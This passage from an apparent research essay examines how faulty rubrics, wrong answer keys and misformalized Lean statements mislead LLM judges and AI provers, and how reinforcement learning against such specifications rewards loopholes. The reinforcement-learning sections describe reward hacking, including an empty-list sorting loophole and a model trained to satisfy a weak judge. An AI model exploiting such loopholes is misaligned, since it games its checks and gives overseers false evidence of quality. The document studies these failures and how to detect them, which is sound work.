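This experiment measured how the rubric affects reliability. No human examiner graded the answers, and Lin acknowledges that judges "can agree and all be wrong". As a check, Lin had the judges grade the official answers, which received 99% of full marks on average. But a wrong official answer would also score highly if the judges compared it with itself.

Each of the 1,147 examples in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a request and two answers, and the judge has to choose the answer that people preferred. Seven language models did this without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with one written by human experts who had not seen the answers.

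The human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points over the models' own. With human rubrics, six of the seven judges scored between 82.5% and 85.3%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 73.4%. Changing the rubric made a much larger difference than replacing one strong judge with another. The gap between rubrics may be smaller on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues selected difficult examples, including many where the worse answer looked more impressive.

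One request was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, while the model's rubric gave credit for a correct calculation and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Generating more rubrics did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32, presumably because the rubrics tended to omit the same things.

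A rubric can also make competent judges worse. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising lawyers assessed answers written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers with rubrics. Pairwise grading changed the method as well as removing the rubric, so the rubrics' content may not be the only cause. The quality levels were also artificial, because the researchers created them by prompting a model.

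Judge quality still matters. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that weak judges could not tell expert writing from a model's, even with rubrics that let stronger judges do so. Lin's cheapest judges were fairly capable, so the 0.2% figure may not hold for much weaker ones.

### When different judges make the same mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to judges that work in different ways. Three were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Another, Jev, is a "decision model", which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts and writes no explanation. The judges graded student essays, chatbot replies and other texts that already had human ratings.

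On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch also checked the language models' verdicts on the items behind Jev's 12 most confident mistakes in each of these datasets. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the mistakes had been independent. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member's.

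The shortened criteria may have caused these errors. The human raters worked from each dataset's own instructions, whereas the judges received shortened versions. On student essays, for example, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, but Jev and the three language models put at most 4% there. The original instructions may have explained what earned a high rating. But a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, received the same criteria for the essays and was almost as accurate as the human raters, so accurate ratings were possible with the shortened text.

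Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot separate missing instructions from habits the models share through training. They changed the judges but never the criteria. They suggest giving the models the raters' original instructions or sample essays for each level, and giving the shortened criteria to untrained people. If those people also rated the essays too low, the shortened criteria would be the more likely cause.

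The wording of a criterion can also help predict the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a program that predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the criteria alone. This does not show that the criteria were faulty, since some good criteria are harder to meet than others.

### Wrong answer keys

An *answer key* is the simplest rubric. Its only criterion is that the answer must match the one given. A wrong key is both too weak and too strict because it admits a wrong answer and excludes the right one.

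In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The experts who wrote the questions also supplied the answer keys. The team wanted questions that the best models of the time could not answer, so they rejected any on which the models matched the key. The remaining questions went to expert reviewers. To grade later models, the team used the language model o3-mini to compare each answer with the key.

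The filter for difficulty also favours wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly will not match a wrong key. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted keys are wrong, models never match these, and they match 85% of the right ones. Then about 19 of the 100 questions pass, and 5 of those, or 26%, have wrong keys. The real filter let through a similar share of questions, about 13,000 from more than 70,000 attempts. The reviewers then had to find the errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

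In July 2025 the research company FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answer keys and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

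The benchmark's makers ran their own check and had revised their paper by September. They found that experts disagreed with 18% of the keys in a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. Part of the gap between 18% and 30% therefore comes from how each team treated disputed answers. Both figures are high for a benchmark whose makers describe its answers as unambiguous and easily verified.

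*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later revision, covered all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys.

One of the wrong keys was for a question about speeding up language models by having a small "draft" model propose words and a larger "target" model accept or reject them. The chance of accepting a word is the target's probability for it divided by the draft's, up to a maximum of 1. The question was how often the target accepts words if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. In the original key, the answer was less than 1 because of rounding differences in computer hardware. A judge that followed this key would mark a correct answer wrong.

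After the revision, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose text or key had changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole benchmark. All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table gained substantially. Experts made the final decisions, but the team also used frontier models to flag suspect keys and suggest repairs. If those models shared a misconception with the models being tested, a revised key could be wrong in a way that raised the tested models' scores.

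### Do judges follow a faulty rubric?

Unlike a proof kernel, judges have outside knowledge and may let it override the rubric. They are therefore not strictly sound, which is sometimes an advantage.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving 13 language model judges deliberately wrong answer keys. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an actor. The judges then graded an answer that matched the wrong key and one that was correct. The table shows results for school science questions, where the wrong key was either a random answer from another question or a plausible mistake.

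| Judge | Wrong key | Answers matching the wrong key that passed | Correct answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 99.8% | 3.6% |

Lee and colleagues kept only plausible mistakes that every judge, including GPT-5, identified as wrong when asked directly. When the key listed one of these mistakes as correct, GPT-4o often still rejected it, but it rarely passed the correct answer either. Its outside knowledge therefore gave some protection against a key that was too weak but very little against one that was too strict. GPT-5 graded almost entirely by the wrong keys.

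Judges departed from the key most often when the replacement answer was absurd or the fact was well known, and they followed a wrong key when it matched their own mistaken belief. They are therefore unlikely to notice many wrong keys in a benchmark like *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the questions are obscure and the wrong keys seemed right to an expert.

Telling the judge to rely only on the key makes it depart from the key less often. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions, measured by whether it followed the key it was given, was 48.7 percentage points lower with random keys than with the original keys. The instruction reduced this gap to 34.1 points. With plausible keys, it reduced the gap only from 22.0 points to 20.2. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it follow random keys less often and plausible keys more often.

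Many developers want judges to follow the key strictly. The prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated graders, tells the judge not to verify the answer itself. This makes sense because judges can also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question before grading it, and found that a judge confident in its own wrong answer would penalise correct ones. The instruction not to verify prevents this error, but it also makes the judge less likely to notice a wrong key.

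People can disagree about whether a judge that departs from the answer key has made an error. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by a language-model judge and counted one as wrong. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The key named an actor from the film, but the judge accepted an answer about the characters in the story. The judge ignored the key but chose the more obvious reading of the question.

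A missing criterion is harder to notice than a wrong key, because nothing in the rubric contradicts what the judge knows. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers about drinking water met every criterion. The judge had been asked to choose between them, and it chose the one it considered healthier. A judge that scores each answer separately can give both full marks, as the judges did with paracetamol and ibuprofen.

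Judges also depart from good rubrics. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted an answer lacked the required complete code, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria it considers at the same time. Disagreement on a panel may therefore come from either a faulty rubric or an unreliable judge.

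A majority vote can overrule judges who notice a faulty rubric, just as it overrules programmers who quietly correct a wrong requirement. If each of three judges has an independent 30% chance of rejecting the ibuprofen answer despite the rubric, at least two will reject it only 21.6% of the time. At least one will reject it 65.7% of the time, but less often if the judges' mistakes are as similar as those Rao and Callison-Burch found. An organiser who reads the objections is more likely to find the missing criterion than one who records only the majority's score, but will also have more false alarms to check.

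## What happens when an AI system is optimised against a wrong specification?

A rubric that gives full marks to the ibuprofen answer does little damage if hardly anyone writes such an answer. It does far more damage if someone collects thousands of answers and keeps the ones that score highest, or trains a model to produce more like them. The rubric and the judges stay the same, but a larger share of the answers that pass are bad.

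### Which problems get solved

Suppose a prover attempts 1,000 open problems written as Lean statements, ten of which were accidentally weakened. If it proves 90% of the weakened statements and 0.1% of the 990 faithful ones, it will produce about nine proofs of weakened statements and one of a faithful statement. Although only 1% of the statements were wrong, about 90% of the accepted proofs will be valid proofs of wrong statements.

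In terms of odds,

odds that an accepted proof is of a weakened statement = odds that a statement is weakened × (solve rate on weakened statements ÷ solve rate on faithful ones).

Here that is 1/99 × 900, or about 9 to 1. The table keeps the ten weakened statements and varies how well the prover does on the others.

| Solve rate on faithful statements | Proofs of faithful statements | Proofs of weakened statements | Share of proofs that are of weakened statements |
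|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 9 | 27% |
| 9% | 89 | 9 | 9% |
| 20% | 198 | 9 | 4% |

The middle rows are close to the results of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that it solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A better prover makes each proof more trustworthy, but the nine bad proofs remain.

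If 1% of the OEIS conjectures had been weakened, about four of the 44 proofs should have been of wrong statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a person reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations, so either fewer than 1% of the conjectures were weakened or the reviewer missed some. The *OEIS Open* benchmark is built from such conjectures, and according to the paper, it is still likely that some are misformalized and that these are easier to resolve than the rest.

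*Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the output of its regular prover runs "primarily reveals misformalizations". The calculation predicts this when the prover can settle few of the faithful statements. Disproofs strengthen the effect, because a statement that is false only because of a formalization error usually has a short disproof, while a serious conjecture usually doesn't.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a simple proving system on 236 open problems from the same collection. The system settled eight, two of them only after the researchers repaired the statement. They list ten problems with defective statements. One is a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces. Its Lean statement left out the standard assumption that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, so it covered spaces nobody had meant to include, which made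 a short disproof possible.

An incorrect statement in one benchmark can also spread to others. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) takes the Lean statements for 50 of its 68 conjectures from *Formal Conjectures*.

The effect also occurs without Lean. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 of the answers, and that mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 solved an unintended reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

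Not all 50 came from errors in the list of problems. Most often, Feng and colleagues say, Aletheia had not been told the website's conventions and chose another legitimate meaning of a technical term. In those cases the website's specification was adequate, but the one Aletheia received was incomplete. Finding this out took longer than checking the proofs. The count of 13 had been substantially higher before the final round of investigation.

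Repeated attempts raise s, the chance that wrong work satisfies the specification. If a system cannot solve a problem as intended, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt of solving it through a loophole, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Searches this long are now routine. Moalla and colleagues report that one accepted proof took 1,123 rounds of submission, feedback and revision.

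### Why training favours the cheap solution

Many developers now train models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. If the checker uses specification S, it rewards answers that satisfy S.

The earlier sorting task, whose specification asks only for ascending order, gives a simplified example of where this leads. At first, 99% of a model's programs are real attempts to sort, and half of those pass. The other 1% return the empty list, which always passes. The developer keeps the programs that pass, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. Each round halves the real attempts and keeps all the empty-list programs, so the ratio of empty-list programs to real attempts doubles. Empty-list programs are the majority after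 seven rounds and 91% of the model's output after ten.

The procedure uses only the programs and their scores, and the empty-list program becomes more common because it passes more reliably. The model doesn't need to know that it is cheating or want to deceive anyone.

The example assumes that the model never gets better at sorting. If practice raised the pass rate of its real attempts to 100%, the ratio would stop changing, and if this happened early, the empty list would stay rare. A loophole is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model finds hard, just as the ten weakened statements mattered most for the weakest prover.

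Too strict and too weak specifications also have different effects on training. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against the others for the same question:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a Lean statement is false, every attempted proof fails and gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. This wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model a bad habit. If a statement is vacuous, training rewards the attempts that derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

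The experiments described below used answer keys, tests and rubrics, not misformalized Lean statements, so applying their results to theorem proving remains an inference. There is evidence that trained provers can come to rely on faults in the checking software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and an independent check of the finished theorem would have caught those proofs.

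### Training on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how real human errors in training data affect a model's accuracy. They took 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correcting. They then trained five models on the original items and on the corrected ones. On a separate benchmark that others had corrected, the models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected items.

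In a second experiment, they trained a mathematics model only on wrong answer keys. The wrong keys were answers the same model had given earlier, so it could easily produce them again. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, but its accuracy on mathematics tests was 8% to 10% lower, so a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the worse model. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box.

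Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses from the same wrong keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but written in an unexpected form. Zhu and Kang removed the correct keys before training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more tolerance of wrong keys. Here too, each wrong key was the model's own most common wrong answer, but the share of wrong keys varied. With up to 30% wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with clean keys. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, and Llama also deteriorated at 50%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many keys were wrong, so the problem could not be seen from the reward.

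These results differ less than they seem to. Zhu and Kang also tried intermediate rates, and accuracy fell by only 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong. They conclude that no rate is safe, whereas the other researchers call small losses robustness. A developer with a cheap, slightly faulty dataset could reasonably accept that loss. With 62% of items faulty, as in BIRD, correcting the data was clearly worth the effort.

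### Why random errors do less harm

The most reassuring result comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in which Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. They reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of answer groups, so that passes became failures and vice versa. With correct results, their main model averaged 0.890 on held-out problems. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the average by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. At 40% and above, the model did much worse.

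The formula for the advantage explains this tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group changes the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.3 the signal is 40% as strong as before but still points the right way. It vanishes only at p = 0.5.

This depends on drawing new random errors in each round, as Plesner and colleagues did. If a problem's results were reversed in one round, they would probably be correct in the next. A wrong answer key pushes the model towards the same wrong answer in every round. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random errors do not represent persistent blind spots.

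Even so, persistent errors can partly cancel if they are unrelated. A wrong answer key for a geometry question and a wrong one for an algebra question push the model in different directions, which may be why it can tolerate 30% wrong keys. A flaw that recurs across the whole dataset doesn't cancel in this way. If every sorting, searching and merging task omits the clause about elements, they all reward the model for returning an empty list.

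When a language model replaces the tests, its errors also tend to recur. Plesner and colleagues had two language models act as judges, predicting whether each program would pass instead of running the tests. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one, all well above the untrained model's 0.487. Each of these results comes from a single run. The smaller judge also made more errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of errors or their pattern lowered the score.

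For errors that really are random, a developer can correct the reward. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, then

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a right answer has an average observed reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The formula converts these averages to 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two corrections based on these error rates improved training with both artificial and real checker errors.

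Zhu and Kang tested one of the two methods on wrong answer keys and supplied the true error rate for the mathematics data, but the method gave no consistent improvement. On the database questions, models trained this way were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on corrected items. Knowing that 62% of the items are faulty doesn't let a developer identify the faulty ones.

### Training on an incomplete rubric

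In medicine and other fields without exact answers, developers often train models on rubric scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the damage done by an unreliable judge from the damage done by the rubric itself.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and repeated this with science prompts. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, to apply the rubrics during training. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers. The researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong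 judge. The model trained with the weak judge had increasingly satisfied that judge rather than the rubric, and using a better judge largely prevented this.

The rubrics were a separate problem. The three frontier models compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

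On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of the weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to correctness or to things it should avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

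Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as correlational because they did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. The verdicts without rubrics came from language models, which could share a bias towards short answers, although such a bias would less easily explain a fall in factual correctness.

Testing on outside questions might not have exposed the decline. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. But 76% of the weight in those rubrics also goes to what an answer contains, and judges again preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics and the original model when they did not.

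Some developers try to limit the damage during training, for example by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step. This can stop a model from relying too heavily on any one criterion, but it can't add a missing one, such as a requirement to warn about drug interactions. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

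### Averaging several reward models

Instead of writing a rubric, developers can show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. Its score then serves as the reward for training another model. With enough training, that model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

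An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same answers. Developers can combine the scores by taking the mean or, more cautiously, the minimum. The table shows invented scores for three answers.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Poor advice that only model 1 overrates | 15 | 4 | 4 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Poor advice that all three overrate | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

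The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because one large mistake can outweigh two sensible scores, while the minimum ranks the good answer above the second. Both rules rank the third answer first. Another approach subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, but all three agree exactly on the third answer, so it receives no penalty.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared these rules for combining scores, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. In one test, they generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. They found no overoptimisation with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but they did find it with the mean when 25% of the training preferences were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation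 but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three separate output layers, which did about as well by the gold model's scores as three complete reward models. The output layers shared most of the network, so separate copies of the shared part seem to have added little in that test.

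These experiments resemble Knight and Leveson's, with the gold model serving as the reference program. In Coste and colleagues' study, the gold model supplied the preferences that the other reward models learned from, and it also scored the result. If it had overrated long answers, the ensemble would have learned to overrate them too, and the error would have counted as success. The results are good evidence that ensembles reduce errors specific to one reward model, but they can't show what happens to errors in the preferences that all the models learned from.

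A small calculation separates the effects of shared and individual errors. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's real quality, an error that all the models share, and an error specific to that model. These are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. Someone generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score across the models. The table shows how far each component of the chosen answer's score is above average.

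| Reward models in the ensemble | Real quality | Shared error | Average of the models' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The ensemble is worth having because it picks better answers. But the shared error in the chosen answer also grows, because the models' individual errors no longer obscure it. If the models all favour something harmful, such as confident false claims, better averaging will lead the ensemble to pick answers that contain more of it.

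Taking the minimum of the judges' scores doesn't solve this either. Mahmoud and colleagues did the equivalent when they calculated their panel's rubric score, crediting a criterion only if all three judges agreed it was met. They used this score to evaluate the model, not to train it. In the runs with the strong judge, this score rose along with the training reward, even though judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model.

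## Which checks can find an error in the specification itself?

A check can reveal an error in a specification only if it uses information from outside the specification, such as a single example of a right answer, a known theorem, the original text or an expert's memory. That information largely determines which errors the check can find. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered what was wrong with their medical rubrics by having judges compare the same answers without the rubrics. The judges could then draw on what they knew about good advice, including things nobody had written into a rubric.

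### Small facts that ought to hold

The cheapest thing to add is a fact about a single case. People who want a sorting program know that 2, 1 should become 1, 2 and not an empty list, even if they have never tried to define sorting. In Lean, the author of a specification can write such facts beside it and try to prove them:

```lean
def SortSpec (xs ys : List Nat) : Prop :=
  List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ys

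example : SortSpec [2, 1] [1, 2] := by simp [SortSpec]
example : ¬ SortSpec [2, 1] [] := by simp [SortSpec]
```

The definition states when `ys` is an acceptable output for the input `xs`, but the familiar clause is missing. Lean accepts the first example and reports an error at the second, because the empty list does satisfy this specification. The author therefore learns of the mistake before anyone has written a program. Tests with only correct outputs would have missed it.

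*Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to include small proved facts of this kind with each new definition. The collection has 2,144 tests, which are sanity checks, and 608 "API" statements, which develop a definition's basic theory so that others can use it. Together they make up 36.4% of its statements. A test that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the definition that wrongly excluded them.

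Settled cases of an open problem can also reveal an error in the specification. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size 4k. They have found examples for every k up to 166, so a contributor can state those cases next to the open one, k = 167. If a prover then disproves a settled case, a definition is probably wrong.

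Such facts are a weak check when the same person writes the definition and the tests, which is often the case. Someone who forgot about zero in the definition may well forget to test it.

### Counterexamples, contradictions and easy proofs

Some checks need no examples from the author, because people rarely mean to state something false or trivial. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, gives a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The definition compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A program that tries small values would find this counterexample almost at once.

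One of the checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built looks for such values, and another tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses alone. For a risky operation such as division, their checkers first try to prove that the operation is safe, and warn only if a short automatic proof fails.

Many of these warnings are false alarms, since the guarantee may be present in a form the checker doesn't recognise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore used language models to screen them. On a hand-labelled set, 89% of the warnings that Gemini 3.0 Flash kept were genuine, but it also discarded 14% of the genuine warnings.

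A prover can find longer arguments than a search through small values can. For a theorem of the form "whenever H holds, C holds", the prover can attempt the theorem, its negation, and a variant with the opposite conclusion.

| What the prover proves | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Some case satisfies H but not C | The statement is false as written |
| H implies C, and H also implies "not C" | H can never hold, so the statement is vacuous |
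| H implies C, in a few lines, for a famous open problem | The statement is probably too weak |
| None of these | Very little |

If a prover proved both a whole statement and its negation, the cause would be a false axiom or a bug in the kernel, not an error in the specification.

*Formal Conjectures* runs AlphaProof on new submissions, so that reviewers can catch some misformalizations before merging them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI provers exposed a missing hypothesis in the Lean version of Erdős problem 56. The Lean version of problem 480 mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero.

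A successful proof of a difficult theorem can also be evidence that its statement is right. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built. The list includes 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern, and the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and it calls the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

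The existence of a proof is good evidence against specification errors that make a theorem false, but almost no evidence against errors that make it too weak. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, states that a list of these groups is complete. If a typing error changed the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, so that it described some other group, the Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof could exist. But if one entry were defined so loosely that every finite simple group matched it, the theorem would be easy to prove.

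### Damaging a program on purpose

A program may satisfy a specification that requires very little. One way to detect such a weak specification is to deliberately introduce errors into a program that people believe is correct, then check whether the altered versions still satisfy the specification. Software testers call these altered versions *mutants*.

The table shows four mutants of a sorting program applied to the input 3, 1, 3, whose correct output is 1, 3, 3. All three specifications require ascending order. The second also requires a number to appear in the output if and only if it appears in the input, and the third also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

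| Mutant | Output | Order only | Order and same members | Order and rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | Empty list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Drops repeats | 1, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Adds a copy of the smallest number | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Sorts downwards | 3, 3, 1 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The three specifications reject one, two and all four of the mutants, respectively. Both mutants that survive the second specification get the number of copies wrong, so it could be improved by constraining that number.

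A surviving mutant doesn't always mean that something is missing. Changing "less than" to "at most" in a sorting program's comparison may make it swap two equal numbers, which leaves the output unchanged. Or the output may change in a way the user doesn't care about, as when any of several shortest routes is acceptable. Someone has to decide whether the change matters, and the method adds that judgement to S.

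The same approach works for test suites. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the SWE-bench tests, targeting plausible wrong patches helped far more than covering more lines of code.

However, a specification can reject every mutant that behaves differently from the original program and still be wrong. Suppose the specification and the original program both treat a year as a leap year exactly when it is divisible by four. Any mutant that gives a different answer for some year violates the specification, so the specification gets a perfect score, even though both it and the program wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. Testing with mutants measures how tightly a specification constrains a program, and it cannot reveal a mistake that the two share.

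### Comparing the statement with its source

A person or model that hasn't seen the original text can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, and someone can then compare the translation with the original. A faithful translation of the faulty Fermat statement would begin "for all natural numbers a, b and c, including zero". A reader who knows that the theorem is about positive numbers should notice the error.

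A language model may instead recognise the theorem and write the familiar version, with positive numbers, in which case the comparison won't reveal the error. Renaming the theorem and removing its comments makes this less likely. Statements in *Formal Conjectures* include an English version as a comment, which a model could copy.

Another method is to show a model both texts and ask whether they differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems drawn from four benchmarks, using faults that people had already reported or corrected. They asked 552 questions, one for each of six kinds of error in each problem. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

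The model answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. Together, the three figures imply about 84 real errors and 320 warnings, about 77 of them correct. The model raised a false alarm on about half of the questions that had no error. A warning therefore raises the chance of an error only from about 15% to 24%. The absence of a warning is more informative, because it lowers the chance to about 3%.

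These percentages depend on the problems chosen, and in a benchmark with fewer errors an even larger share of the warnings would be false. The model did best on wrong definitions and omitted conditions, where the discrepancy is often explicit. It did much worse on mistranslated hypotheses and goals, and worst on errors in the English problem itself. But the whole run cost $6.86, so the model is a cheap way to decide what an expert should read first. The audit of the expert-reviewed *Annals* statements suggests that newer models may be more accurate, though nobody knows how many mistakes that audit missed.

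### What an expert reader adds

The *Riemann hypothesis*, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Because the problem is so famous, people often post supposed proofs of it, and experts can dismiss many of them by reading only the theorem statement.

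In April 2025 somebody posted Lean code for a theorem about the Riemann hypothesis, and the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which preserves discussions from Lean's forum, records the response. The theorem stated that all numbers built in a certain way were zeros, and the construction forced those numbers onto the critical line. Mathematicians have long known that some zeros lie on that line, but the theorem did not state that there were no other zeros.

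Another discussion, from September 2025, concerned a theorem named `RH` that applied only to functions with a particular symmetry between s and 1 − s. A reader tested whether the zeta function has this symmetry by comparing its values at −2 and at 3, which is 1 − (−2) (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The values are 0 and about 1.202, so the zeta function lacks the symmetry and the theorem does not apply to it.

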